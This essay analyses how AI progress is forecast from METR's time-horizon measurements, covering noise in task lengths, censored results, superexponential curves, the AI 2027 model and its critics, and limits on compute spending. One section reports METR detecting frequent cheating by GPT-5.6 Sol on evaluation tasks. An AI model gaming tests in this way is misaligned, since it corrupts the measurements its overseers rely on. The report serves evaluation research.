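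About 15% of the tasks are public, so an AI model might have seen them in training. For most models, removing the public tasks changes the 50% horizon by no more than 10%, but for Opus 4.6 it cuts the horizon by 40%. Nearly all of that drop comes from RE-Bench, a set of five research-engineering tasks. Opus 4.5 had failed every attempt at one of them, while Opus 4.6 succeeded every time. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised RE-Bench. METR suspects that Opus 4.6 is particularly good at this type of problem. If so, the private-only figure does not correct an error in the original estimate, but the gap between the two still shows how much five tasks can change the result.

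Capping task lengths at eight hours tests whether a few badly overestimated lengths caused the high horizons. It lowers recent models' horizons by only 10% to 15%, which METR finds reassuring. However, the capped estimate for Opus 4.6 is over ten hours, and no task in the capped data is longer than eight, so the part of the estimate above eight hours depends on the shape of the fitted curve.

Noise in the task lengths may have a larger effect. METR calculates that 80% of individual human times fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates within a factor of four. The tasks listed as longest are likely to be ones whose lengths came out too high. METR estimated the resulting bias by adding more random noise to the lengths, measuring how far the horizons moved, and extending that relationship back to zero noise. This is also an extrapolation,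 and METR cannot rule out any reduction in the horizons from 0% to 60%. Encouragingly, the different curves agree much better after the correction, putting Opus 4.6's horizon between 6.8 and 7.9 hours on all tasks.

Most of these changes lower the estimate, but one that METR listed and had not tried, accounting for people who failed a task, could raise it. Because METR averages only the successful times, a task that several professionals failed can look shorter than it is. ErnestScribbler included the failures and found that horizons rose by 28% to 47%, which would put Opus 4.6 at 15 to 18 hours. All the results in the table are within METR's confidence interval, although the lowest is right at its edge.

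Such errors cancel out of the growth rate, which mostly determines the forecast date, only if they affect old and new models alike. A bias that raises only the latest points makes growth look too fast. METR found that noise in the task lengths made no substantial difference to 50% horizons before Opus 4.5, because earlier models were far from the end of the suite.

A rough calculation shows the possible size of the effect. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about 60 minutes a year before Opus 4.6. The table below draws a line through only those two models, and extends it to a work-year of 2,000 hours:

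| Horizon of Opus 4.6 | Doubling time since Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Further wait for a work-year horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 12.0 hours | 3.2 months | 24 months |
| 7.6 hours | 3.9 months | 31 months |
| 5.3 hours | 4.7 months | 40 months |

A line through two models exaggerates the problem, since the slope would vary less with more models. ErnestScribbler used a longer series and so found that the doubling time hardly changed. But ErnestScribbler could not use that analysis to test whether METR had recruited stronger people for the harder tasks. If it had, the hard tasks would look too short compared with the easy ones, and the doubling time could change.

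### GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026 the estimates for another AI model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, differed by far more. METR detected cheating more often than with any public model it had tested using the same basic set-up. Its estimate of the horizon depends almost entirely on how it scores those attempts. The last column below assumes that horizons double every four months:

| What METR does with the cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% interval | Wait for a work-year horizon |
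|---|---|---|---|
| Counts them as failures (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | 30 months |
| Drops them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | 19 months |
| Counts them as successes | over 270 hours | none given | under 12 months |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* compares this to a bathroom scale that shows 130 pounds when someone is barefoot and over 3,000 when they wear boots. Anyone would stop trusting that scale. METR said that none of the three figures was a robust measurement.

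Dropping the disputed attempts gave by far the widest interval, with an upper end of 11,400 hours, or more than five work-years. The interval was so wide because METR was left with no data for several informative long tasks. Long tasks can show where a model starts to fail, so they limit how high the horizon estimate can go. Most of the remaining evidence is that the model does well on shorter tasks, which is about as likely with a horizon of 100 hours as with one of 5,000.

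Dropping the attempts also assumes that the model would have done as well on them as it did on similar tasks where it didn't cheat. If it cheated mainly when it could not find an honest solution, 71 hours is too high. Counting the attempts as failures, which gives 11.3 hours, assumes that it could not have solved any of those tasks honestly. Counting them as successes, which gives 270 hours, assumes that it could have solved them all. Apart from ordinary sampling error, the truth should therefore lie between these two figures, which are 4.6 doublings apart, and there is no particular reason to prefer 71 hours within that range.

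METR still had to judge what the model could do. It concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art and would not enable fully automated AI research. It based this on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities.

METR only had to decide whether the model had passed a very high threshold, so it didn't need an exact horizon. Relying on the trend is reasonable for that purpose, because most new models are only a little better than the ones before them, and a huge leap needs stronger evidence than a disputed test result.

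The argument becomes circular if a forecaster uses the conclusion as evidence for the trend. Suppose that the trend predicts a horizon of 24 hours for June 2026, with a standard error of one doubling. METR's figure of 71 hours has a standard error of roughly 2.5 doublings, judging by the width of its interval. The usual way to combine two estimates is to weight each by one over the square of its error:

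weight on the test = (1 / 2.5²) / (1 / 2.5² + 1 / 1²) = 0.14

The combined estimate is 28 hours, with 86% of the weight on the trend. This is a fair guess about the model's ability. But if the forecaster plots it on a chart, it will look like a new measurement that landed almost on the trend line, when it is there mostly because the forecaster assumed it would be. If forecasters do this with every unclear result, their charts will keep showing the old rate of growth even after progress has sped up.

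A forecaster who wants to test the trend should instead enter the model's result as a range wide enough to cover all three scoring methods. The result will then barely affect the slope, which is appropriate for such a poor measurement. The other benchmark scores are better evidence because they don't depend on the time-horizon trend. But they came from the company that built the model, and outsiders may not have seen all of them.

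### "At least 16 hours"

With Claude Mythos Preview, the problem was that the tasks were not hard enough. When METR added an early version of the model to its chart in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. A forecaster can use the result as a horizon of at least 16 hours.

Statisticians call this a censored measurement, one that shows only that the true value lies above or below some bound. Medical researchers face the same problem when a trial ends while some patients are still alive. They know those patients survived at least as long as the trial, and they would badly underestimate survival if they recorded its last day as the date of death.

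Writers can easily turn a bound into a value by accident. Faster, Please's *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* described Mythos Preview as completing some tasks that would take skilled humans roughly 16 hours. The newsletter included METR's warning about noise, but a reader could still think the model's score was 16 hours.

In an invented example, the best model's horizon doubles every four months, from 1 hour to 2, 4 and 8. The next three models, also four months apart, all exceed a test limit of 16 hours. The forecaster fits a line to the logarithms of the horizons and assumes a typical error of half a doubling:

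| What the forecaster does with models over the limit | Doubling time after one such model | Doubling time after three |
|---|---|---|
| Enters them as exactly 16 hours | 4.0 months | 5.6 months |
| Leaves them out | 4.0 months | 4.0 months |
| Enters them as "at least 16 hours" | 3.6 months | 3.6 months |

Entering exactly 16 hours for a model beyond the test's range does no visible harm at first, because that value happens to be on the trend. After three such models, the chart has a plateau caused by the test's upper limit, and a forecaster might mistake it for progress levelling off.

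Leaving out models that exceed the test's limit preserves the old doubling time regardless of what the new models can do. It also biases the data if models scatter around the trend, as real ones do. When the trend reaches the 16-hour limit, about half of the new models will exceed it, and only the weaker half will stay in the data. With a typical error of half a doubling, the remaining models are about 24% below the trend on average.

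METR's chart may have a bias of this kind. After the May update, the chart still had no horizons for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. METR explains that it has limited capacity and does not try to cover every release. But it also publishes only the estimates it is confident in, and horizons are now hardest to estimate for the strongest models.

The correct method changes one term in the calculation. To fit a line, the forecaster looks for the slope and level that make the data most likely. An ordinary measurement contributes the probability density of its exact value. A censored one contributes the probability that the true value is above the limit:

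contribution = 1 − Φ((log of the limit − log of the predicted value) / typical error)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the line predicts exactly 16 hours, the contribution is 0.5, and a steeper line would raise it. That is why the doubling time in the example falls from 4.0 to 3.6 months after one model passes the limit. If the line already predicts 32 hours, the contribution is 0.98 and can hardly rise further. The later two models therefore add almost nothing.

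This method prevents a false slowdown, but it cannot measure the size of a speed-up. If the three models had horizons of 32, 128 and 512 hours, the forecaster would still record each as "at least 16 hours" and calculate the same doubling time of 3.6 months.

The real limit is less clear-cut than the one in the example. METR's notice is about reliability and does not guarantee that Mythos Preview's true horizon is above 16 hours. Some of the changes that lower the estimate for Opus 4.6 from 12 hours to between 5 and 8 might also bring Mythos Preview below 16. A careful forecaster would give some probability to values below 16 hours, and would also treat Opus 4.6 as partly censored because its interval extends to 66 hours.

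Some forecasters switch to the 80% horizon, which stays within the tested range for longer. Naam puts it at 4 hours for Mythos Preview, which METR's tasks can still measure. But occasional failures on easy tasks lower the 80% horizon, and METR's alternative curves can double it for recent models.

Forecasters can also infer the horizon from another measure. Naam describes a chart in which Benjamin Todd, the founder of 80,000 Hours, uses Anthropic's internal capability index to estimate that the strongest available models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. To convert scores to horizons in this way, the forecaster has to assume that the relationship between them among weaker models continues past the point where METR can measure horizons reliably, so the result is not an independent check on that assumption.

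### What longer tasks can and can't fix

The obvious remedy is a harder test. METR published one on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America, METR added tasks that it estimates would take humans far longer than those in the original suite, and found that some capabilities are still improving exponentially.

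Adding longer tasks raises the limit of the test, so a forecaster can replace some lower bounds with estimates. But timing people on these tasks is expensive, because a single attempt at a 100-hour task takes two and a half working weeks and METR's method needs successful attempts. Researchers could estimate the lengths instead, but judging by the existing tasks, errors of up to a factor of four would be common.

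Changing the test can also create a break in the trend. When METR enlarged its suite in January, it re-estimated horizons for only 14 of the 33 models that already had them (METR, 2026). Some of the others were no longer available, some needed major changes to the software that runs them, and some had been too far behind the best models to affect the trend. A forecaster who combines old and new results has to check that models tested on both suites have similar horizons on each.

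The November update also included tasks that need judgement. Models failed to design useful AI evaluations and did worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. Newsroom America links this weakness to reinforcement learning, a training method that works well when a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics. The method is harder to apply to tasks such as choosing a new research direction, where success is poorly defined or slow to confirm. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who welcomed the new tasks, was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended work.

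These results matter for any model that has passed the end of the original test. Such a model's horizon of "at least 16 hours" applies to tasks with clear instructions and automatic scoring. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* notes that METR rates its tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, that the average task has 3.2 of them, and that none has more than 8. If the milestone is automating research, the forecaster is extrapolating to messier work as well as to longer tasks, and adding more long, tidy tasks to the test would help only with length.

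Nor can the forecaster assume that equal multiples of length are equally hard. METR's curve has this assumption built in, because it uses the logarithm of task length directly. Nguyen and Fithian replaced it with a flexible function f:

log-odds of success = ability − β × f(log of task length)

Nguyen and Fithian required f never to fall as tasks get longer, and otherwise let the results of 26 AI models on 228 tasks determine its shape. Apart from a flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes, f was close to a straight line. The flexible version predicted left-out results better than a straight line did on all 12 accuracy measures. Much of the improvement came from AI models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, so the estimates for the latest models change little. They do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

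Their finding matters more beyond the range of the data. Nobody knows the shape of f for tasks longer than about 30 hours, and Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why it should stay straight. Suppose the ability of AI models keeps rising at a steady rate. If f is flat between 30 and 300 hours, the horizon will increase tenfold with almost no gain in ability, but if f is steep there, the horizon will barely increase. A forecaster looking only at horizons would see very rapid progress in the first case and almost none in the second, although the models would be improving at the same rate in both.

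Forecasters can avoid this problem by plotting ability itself, which the same calculation provides. When Nguyen and Fithian rescaled their ability scores to fit METR's chart, the scores almost coincided with METR's horizons, and matched them more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's own horizon estimates did. METR's trend may therefore track growing ability well even where it is a questionable measure of task length. But a forecaster who extends the ability trend still has to choose what level of ability represents the milestone, and no one has measured how much ability a task of one work-year requires.

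## What does it mean when a fitted curve reaches infinity at a finite date?

A fitted curve reaches infinity at a finite date when the forecaster has chosen a formula in which doubling times shrink so quickly as the quantity grows that infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time. Nothing will be infinite on that date. Either growth will stop following the curve before then, or the unit of measurement will stop making sense while the ability it measures stays finite. A forecaster can still use the earlier part of the curve, but needs a good reason to expect growth to keep speeding up until the milestone being forecast, and the measurements alone rarely provide one.

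### Infinitely many doublings in 40 months

The simplest formula for superexponential growth makes the percentage growth rate depend on the size of the quantity, H:

dH/dt = k × H^(1+e)

Here k sets the pace and e describes how strongly the growth rate depends on H. If e is zero, the curve is an ordinary exponential. If e is above zero, dividing both sides by H^(1+e) and integrating from the starting value H₀ gives:

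1/H₀^e − 1/H^e = e × k × t

As H grows without limit, the term 1/H^e shrinks to zero, and that happens at a definite time:

t = 1 / (e × k × H₀^e)

This is the finite-time singularity. Any e above zero produces one. For the same initial growth rate, a smaller e only delays it.

AI forecasters usually describe the same curve by its doublings. The first doubling takes a time D, and each later one takes a fraction r of the time before it. The time for n doublings is then:

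D × (1 − r^n) / (1 − r)

Since r^n shrinks towards zero, infinitely many doublings finish by time D / (1 − r). The two descriptions match when e = log₂(1/r). With D = 4 months and r = 0.9, e is about 0.15 and the curve reaches infinity after 40 months. The fortieth doubling takes two days. By the end of it, a time horizon that started at one hour would exceed 500 million work-years, with more than two weeks left before the curve reaches infinity.

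The table shows how many months the doublings take when the first one takes four:

| r | 10 doublings | 20 doublings | Infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (exponential) | 40 | 80 | never |
| 0.95 | 32 | 51 | 80 |
| 0.92 | 28 | 41 | 50 |
| 0.9 | 26 | 35 | 40 |
| 0.85 | 21 | 26 | 27 |

Ten extra doublings make the milestone about a thousand times higher. On an exponential, they add 40 months to the forecast, but with r = 0.9 they add only 9. Two forecasters who agree on D and r will therefore give similar dates, even if they disagree widely about how long a horizon the milestone requires. But even a small disagreement about r will move their dates apart, since lowering r from 0.95 to 0.85 halves the time for 20 doublings.

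The value of r is hard to measure. After one year, a horizon on the curve with r = 0.9 is only 1.3 times as long as on the exponential, which is less than the usual error in METR's estimate for a single model. After two years it is 6.5 times as long and the difference is obvious, but by then 24 of the 40 months before the curve reaches infinity have passed.

### The population doomsday of 13 November 2026

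In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, who worked in electrical engineering at the University of Illinois, published a formula for world population in *Science*. They had collected 24 estimates covering the period from the time of Christ to 1958, and they fitted:

population = 179 billion / (2026.87 − year)^0.99

The formula typically missed the population estimates by about 7%. It reaches infinity near the end of 2026, and the three engineers gave the date as Friday, 13 November. In the growth equation above, e is about 1, so the population roughly doubles whenever the remaining time halves.

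The paper also proposed a mechanism. In most species, crowding slows growth because individuals compete for food. But people can communicate and cooperate, so a larger population might protect itself better against nature and grow faster. Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* listed the prediction's other assumptions, including no nuclear war, a cooperative world society and an unlimited food supply. The date was evidently a joke, but the paper used it to make a serious case for smaller families.

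The predicted day has now passed, with a little over 8 billion people alive, but the formula did well for a long time. In 1987 Stuart Umpleby published an article in *Science* called *World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule*. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, notes that the population was still ahead of the formula in 1994, halfway to the predicted date. According to *End of the world in 2026?*, the population left the curve only around 2000.

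The trend had broken much earlier. The economist David Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, notes that population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since halved. The formula required a growth rate of about 1 divided by the number of years left until the curve reached infinity, or 1.7% in 1968, 2.1% in 1980 and 3% in 1994. Because growth in 1968 was faster than required, the population built up a lead over the curve that took decades to disappear. Anyone who compared only population size with the curve would have thought the forecast was succeeding for about 30 years after growth began to slow.

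Growth slowed because extra output stopped leading to extra people. Davidson's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021) attributes the long acceleration before that to labour, capital and technology all being able to accumulate. More output supported more people, who had more ideas, which raised output again. This feedback ended with the demographic transition, in which richer societies had fewer children. The slowdown did not require a shortage of food or space, and nothing in the data up to 1958 showed that it would happen.

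The engineers gave the singularity's date a margin of plus or minus 5.5 years, which covered only the uncertainty in fitting the formula to the estimates and assumed that the formula would stay true. A missed date does not refute this type of curve. *End of the world in 2026?* reports that a curve with a slightly different exponent and a singularity around 2100 also fits the population data reasonably well.

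### An economic explosion in 2047

Roodman fitted a similar curve to gross world product (the value of everything the world economy produces in a year) from 10,000 BCE to 2019. He chose output over population because he thought it was a better indicator of the capacity to innovate. Economic growth has not slowed as much as population growth, so his curve had not already failed when he fitted it.

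He also added random shocks to the equation, such as plagues and wars, so that history could have gone differently. He hoped this would make an infinite economy possible but not inevitable. But once fitted to the data, the equation gave only a 1 in 10^69 chance that the economy would never reach infinity. The median year for reaching it was 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way.

These odds are so extreme because, as Roodman says, they leave out any doubt about the model's structure. He also found signs that the structure is wrong. He repeatedly fitted the equation to the data before a given year and checked where the next value fell among its predictions. The values for 1820, 1870 and 1913 were all above the 90th percentile, and the four values since 1990 were all low. If the model were right, the percentiles would be spread evenly, and a high one would not tend to follow another.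 The curve also implies that growth will soon speed up sharply. To get from $74 trillion in 2019 to the curve's $500 trillion in 2037, the economy would have to double every six and a half years, while the most recent doubling took 19 years.

Roodman calls the infinite economy an "impossible future", but he takes the curve as a sign of instability, because any system that grows faster as it gets larger can run out of control. The result could be an economic boom larger than the industrial revolution, or a collapse caused by environmental damage or AI, and he thinks a mixture is more likely than either alone. In a later paper, Roodman (2026) again gets a median date of 2047. He concludes that theory explains accelerating growth more easily than constant growth, and that the world economy may be less stable than the last two centuries suggest.

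On this interpretation, the infinity is evidence about the range of possible futures but very weak evidence about the date. A forecaster who accepts this interpretation should widen the forecast in both directions. Using 2047 as an arrival date would repeat the mistake of 1960.

### The curve in *AI 2027*

The *AI 2027* forecasting model, published in April 2025, predicted the arrival of a superhuman coder. This is an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company can do, but much faster and more cheaply. The simpler of the model's two methods extends METR's 80% time horizon from 15 minutes, with a first doubling time of 4.5 months, to the horizon that each forecaster thinks a superhuman coder would need.

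The AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, written in late 2025, reports that the forecasters gave 45% weight to superexponential growth and 10% to slower-than-exponential growth, leaving 45% for exponential growth. In the superexponential case, each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, so the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months.

Those 45 months are how long the wait would be if research continued at its 2024 pace. In all three cases, the model then shortens the wait because better AI speeds up AI research, so even the "exponential" case accelerates in calendar time. The superexponential case also accelerates because longer horizons are inherently easier to double.

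A curve that reaches infinity at a finite date makes the forecast depend less on the chosen threshold. Lifland thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of 10 years, 80 times the 1.5 months that his colleague Nikola Jurkovic thought would be enough. With 2,000-hour work-years and before any speed-up from AI, an exponential curve reaches Jurkovic's threshold in 45 months and Lifland's in 73. The superexponential curve reaches them in 29 and 37 months, which reduces the gap from 28 months to eight.

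### titotal's objections

The pseudonymous titotal, in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, examined the model's code in June 2025. titotal is a computational physicist, and worked out the equation that the forecasters had described only in words:

H = H₀ × (1 − αt/T)^(ln 2 / ln(1 − α))

Here T is the first doubling time and α is the reduction with each doubling, which was 0.1. The equation has no sensible value after the singularity, so for 2030 it gives a horizon that involves the square root of minus one. titotal accepted that this alone does not make the curve wrong, because an approximation can work over a short period and the model stops using the curve once it reaches the threshold. But titotal wanted strong evidence for such an unusual curve and did not find any.

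One objection is that the date of infinity, T/α, does not depend on the starting horizon. A Reddit user replaced the 15-minute starting horizon with 15 nanoseconds, and the most likely arrival date was still mid-2026, although the median moved to 2035. Starting from 15 nanoseconds adds 36 doublings on the way to Lifland's threshold, which lengthen the exponential forecast by more than 13 years but the superexponential one by only eight months.

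The AI Futures Project replied that one should not lower the starting horizon without changing anything else. If longer horizons are easier to double, an AI with a shorter horizon must have a longer doubling time, so the whole curve has to move to the right. In the earlier example with D = 4 months and r = 0.9, an AI whose horizon was really one minute instead of one hour would be about six doublings further back on the same curve. Its next doubling would take 7.5 months, and its horizon would reach infinity in 75 months instead of 40.

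That answers the nanosecond test, which combined a very weak AI with the growth rate of a much stronger one, but it does not make the forecast any better supported. Forecasters measure the present doubling time directly, so the date depends mostly on that and on r, which nobody has measured. In January 2026, METR made the same criticism of the project's later model. It found the argument for eventual superexponential growth good, but warned that the model is highly sensitive to the strength of the effect, on which there is little data. In that model, r has a median of 0.92. *AGI both does and doesn't have an infinite time horizon* found that changing it to 1 moves the arrival of superintelligence from July 2034 to after 2045. In the original model, r was fixed at 0.9 in every superexponential simulation until Lifland updated it.

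titotal also objected that the data could not justify the curve. To show this, titotal fitted two superexponential curves to METR's 11 data points, each with three adjustable numbers. They matched the past almost equally well. By 2030 one had reached infinity and the other had reached a few months. *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* came to a similar conclusion with a more elaborate statistical model. titotal's further complaint, that the model could not reproduce past progress, turned out to be partly due to a bug.

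The bug was in the calculation of how much AI speeds up research. The model assumed a speed-up of about 1.1x at the start and 8.5x when the superhuman coder arrives. For the halfway point, the code took the geometric mean of these two numbers, which is 3.06x. Lifland had meant to subtract 1 from each number, take the geometric mean, and add the 1 back, which gives 1.87x. Fixing this delayed the median by nine months. The project made the corrections and improvements suggested by titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, and a few small ones of its own. All the changes together moved the median with Lifland's parameters from August 2027 to November 2029 and lowered the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to 30%.

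These corrections moved the forecast by more than two years, and at least nine months of that was unrelated to the singularity. Critics may have found the bug partly because the infinite curve drew their attention. The project kept the curve and said it should have given superexponential growth a probability above 45%.

### How much weight can the measurements support?

Jacob Hilton, who works at ARC, a research group that studies the theory of AI safety, proposes a stricter limit. In *Jacob Hilton's Shortform*, he says he thinks it unreasonable to give more than about 5% weight to a superexponential fit to METR's measurements. He objects to measuring how much the trend has been speeding up and projecting that acceleration forward. He still considers superexponential growth fairly likely at some point, once AI speeds up AI research, and he would not be surprised if the next few years were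 faster than the last few.

He mainly argues that the recent speed-up has an ordinary explanation. The newest models in the data were reasoning models trained with reinforcement learning. Companies had only just begun to use this method on a large scale, so they could very quickly increase the computation it used. Once it uses as much computation as the older methods, that computation can grow only as fast as theirs, and the trend should return towards its long-term pace. Another new method might cause another burst, but the shape of the present one does not show how often such bursts happen. The five-year trend is a better guide because it may already include earlier bursts.

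Hilton also has a theoretical reason to expect an exponential. An AI learning a task twice as long gets feedback half as often, so it should need about twice as much computation to learn it. If computation grows exponentially, so should the horizon. He suggests using the last year of data to predict one year ahead, and the last five years to predict five years ahead.

In his reply, Lifland agreed with most of this. He puts slightly more weight on the data than Hilton does, but said they barely distinguish between the two kinds of curve, and that the project had included superexponential growth for conceptual reasons. Hilton's 5% is therefore about a fit to the measurements, while Lifland's 45% is about what he expects for any reason.

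Lifland's conceptual argument is that later doublings should be easier because long tasks depend on a small set of general skills, such as planning, dividing up the work and noticing mistakes. Going from a 1-hour task to a 10-hour task requires new skills, but someone who can make steady progress on a project for a million years needs no new skill to continue for ten million. *Are AI time horizons inherently superexponential?* makes a similar case for more realistic lengths, suggesting with considerable uncertainty that an AI that can do weeks of real work might need only slight changes to do years of it.

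Hilton doubts that such skills exist. He suspects that a ten-million-year project is harder than ten separate million-year projects, because someone has to combine ten extremely complicated results. titotal adds that an AI can learn from far more tutorials and worked examples for short tasks than for year-long ones.

Nobody has measured the difficulty of such tasks, so Lifland tried to test his intuition by estimating how hard it would be to double the horizon at different lengths, without checking what his answers implied for the model. Comparing the step from 1 to 4 hours with the step from 1 to 4 weeks gave an r of about 0.93. Comparing weeks with years gave about 0.7. He expects the effect to become substantial only at horizons of weeks to months, so a constant r of 0.9 makes the curve speed up too much at first and too little later. The project kept a constant r in its next model because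 it had found no better formula that was equally simple.

These estimates are the best available, but they are guesses by a forecaster who already favoured the curve, and he calls them weak evidence. They suggest that the curve's shape comes from convenience at least as much as from the argument for it.

Progress in mathematics may provide a real test of whether AI is improving faster than exponentially. In a later note, Hilton quotes the AI researcher Noam Brown, who observed that AI had moved each year to problems that take a human expert about ten times as long: 5 seconds, 1 minute, 10 minutes, then 100 minutes for the International Mathematical Olympiad. At that rate, the next step would be about 15 hours. Brown had thought an AI might solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of a set of famous open questions, in 2028, and says it happened much sooner. Mathematicians can spend thousands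 of hours on one hard problem, so the jump looks faster than exponential.

Hilton says a careful study confirming this would be substantial evidence against his view. No one has done such a study yet, and there are good reasons for caution. Companies announce the open problems their AI solves but not the many it fails to solve, whereas a time horizon requires a stated success rate across all of them. Epoch AI's capability index for mathematics has not clearly accelerated either, although Hilton notes that time horizons could accelerate even if the index does not.

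### What would an infinite time horizon be?

The strongest argument for the singularity comes from METR's original paper and does not depend on the trend. Suppose an AI can complete every task that human experts can, at any length, at least 80% of the time. No task is long enough to bring its success rate below 80%, so its 80% horizon is infinite. If anyone builds such an AI, the horizon must go from finite to infinite by the date it is built, which no exponential can do.

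When *AI 2027* came out, its forecasters were reluctant to rely on this argument. They wrote that it was unclear whether horizons would ever become infinite, because AI systems might keep doing worse on longer tasks. titotal pointed out that this was the only argument for a curve that reaches infinity. By the end of 2025, the project had adopted it as one of its two main reasons.

Part of the disagreement comes from the definition. The project calls an AI's horizon infinite if the AI can do whatever humans can do, however long they take. The idea sounds absurd if it is instead taken to mean that no task is too hard for the AI. The definition also requires the AI to work as fast as a human and to use computation in proportion to the human's time, so longer tasks come with more time and computation. This may help the AI more than the extra length hurts it. Its success rate might rise with task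 length, or fall but level off above 80%, and either would make the horizon infinite. The project considers a fall below 80% at some enormous length less likely, but does not rule it out.

Hilton objects that an infinite horizon requires perfect reliability. Suppose that an AI succeeds at million-year tasks 99% of the time, and that a ten-million-year task consists of ten of these in a row. If the failures are independent, the AI succeeds 90% of the time at ten million years and 50% of the time at 69 million, so its 50% horizon is finite. Lifland called this the main argument pushing him away from a singularity, although he found it hard to believe that the best possible AI would almost always fail at tasks of some length.

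The project's response includes a thought experiment about human programmers who work 100 times faster than normal. If they can try a task 100 times and recognise a correct result, they need only a 2% chance of success per attempt to succeed more than 80% of the time. An AI could similarly avoid the accumulating failures Hilton describes by checking its work and starting again. But this works only if the human success rate on very long tasks does not fall towards zero, and if the AI can tell when it has succeeded.

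In Nguyen and Fithian's terms, the two sides disagree about how difficulty changes with task length beyond the roughly 30 hours that METR's tasks cover. If difficulty keeps rising, as Hilton expects, every AI has a finite horizon. If difficulty levels off, an AI whose ability grows at a steady rate will eventually pass the highest difficulty, and its horizon will then be infinite.

Even if the argument is correct, we can infer little from it about the years before the singularity. A horizon could grow exponentially until shortly before the AI matches humans at everything and only then shoot up. The project admits that this is conceivable but thinks such an abrupt change is unlikely, so it expects a gradual acceleration. That is a reasonable guess, but the infinite horizon doesn't imply it, let alone that each doubling from now on will take 10% less time than the last.

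An infinite horizon can also come from the way the horizon is calculated. Some people compare an AI with human reliability instead of using a fixed 50%, since humans also fail more often at longer tasks. The horizon is then the length at which the AI's success curve drops below the human one:

number of doublings in length = AI's lead on short tasks / difference between the two slopes

Take an invented AI that starts with a lead of 2 on one-minute tasks, measured in log-odds, and loses 0.2 of it each time the length doubles. It falls behind humans after 10 doublings, at about 17 hours. Suppose that the difference between the slopes then shrinks by 0.05 each year:

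| Year | Difference between slopes | Horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 17 hours |
| 1 | 0.15 | 170 hours |
| 2 | 0.10 | 9 work-years |
| 3 | 0.05 | 9 million work-years |
| 4 | 0 | infinite |

The horizon can become infinite at a finite date even if the AI improves by the same amount every year. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* discusses a similar case, in which a Claude model's curve had nearly the same slope as that of METR's human testers, so the two crossed at 3.7 million work-years. No one concluded that the model could run a project of that length. METR's tasks lasted hours, and everything beyond that came from extending the two curves.

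### Keeping the curve up to the milestone

If growth will eventually stop following the formula, as population growth did, the date of the singularity has no meaning. A forecaster can use the curve only while the mechanism behind it keeps working, and should check how fast growth would have to be at the milestone. If the horizon's first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 90% as long as the one before, the doubling time falls to about six weeks after 10 doublings and two weeks after 20. A two-week doubling time is hard to believe while companies take months to train a new model.

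A simple remedy is to set a minimum doubling time. The curve then speeds up until it reaches that minimum and continues as an ordinary exponential, with no singularity:

| Minimum doubling time | 10 doublings | 20 doublings | Infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26 months | 35 months | 40 months |
| 1 month | 26 months | 37 months | never |
| 2 months | 27 months | 47 months | never |
| 4 months (exponential) | 40 months | 80 months | never |

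For a milestone 10 doublings away, removing the infinity changes the date by at most a month, while replacing the whole curve with an exponential adds 14 months. The early date comes from the assumption that the next ten doublings will speed up. For a nearby milestone, the forecaster should therefore judge the curve on the evidence for that speed-up rather than reject it because it ends in infinity. At 20 doublings, the minimum doubling time begins to matter, and a forecaster who leaves it out will be too confident about the date.

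The infinity may instead show that the time horizon is about to stop being a useful measure. The curve can then be correct right up to that point, and D / (1 − r) is a real forecast of when AI will be able to do any task humans can. Every milestone that consists of human work has to come before that date, which is why a thousandfold higher requirement adds only a few months. However, the forecaster should not treat the steep rise at the end as an explosion in ability. METR's original paper warned that an infinite horizon does not mean an arbitrarily capable AI.

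Other measures can help distinguish these cases. The AI Futures Project's best guess is that the ECI rises linearly as effective compute grows exponentially, even while time horizons curve upwards. If growth in time horizons sped up but growth in the ECI did not, that would suggest a change in what the horizon measures. A forecaster would also have to allow for faster research, which could speed up growth in both.

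The choice matters most when the milestone requires an infinite horizon, as the Automated Coder may. If the formula holds until the horizon becomes infinite, the forecast is D / (1 − r), or 40 months in the example. If growth departs from the formula before then, the curve gives no date for the milestone.

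## Can limits on money, power and chips show which extrapolations fail?

Limits on inputs can show that a trend must end by a certain date, but not that it will last until then. A forecaster works out what the trend consumes, such as money, electricity or chips, extends that consumption along with the trend, and finds the date when it would exceed the most that could be supplied. Time horizons have no known maximum, but the training runs behind them need money and power, which are limited.

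### From a billion dollars to a trillion

Suppose that the largest training run costs $1 billion and that nobody could spend more than $1.2 trillion on one. That ceiling is generous, because it exceeds an estimate of what the big cloud companies could spend in a year on everything they build. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* gives the estimate, from Bank of America, that their capital spending could reach $1,163 billion in 2027. The cost of a training run would have to grow 1,200-fold to reach the ceiling, which takes 6.5 years if it triples every year. If it doubles every 3.4 months, the rate OpenAI found for training compute up to 2018, it grows 11.5-fold a year and reaches the ceiling in 2.9 years.

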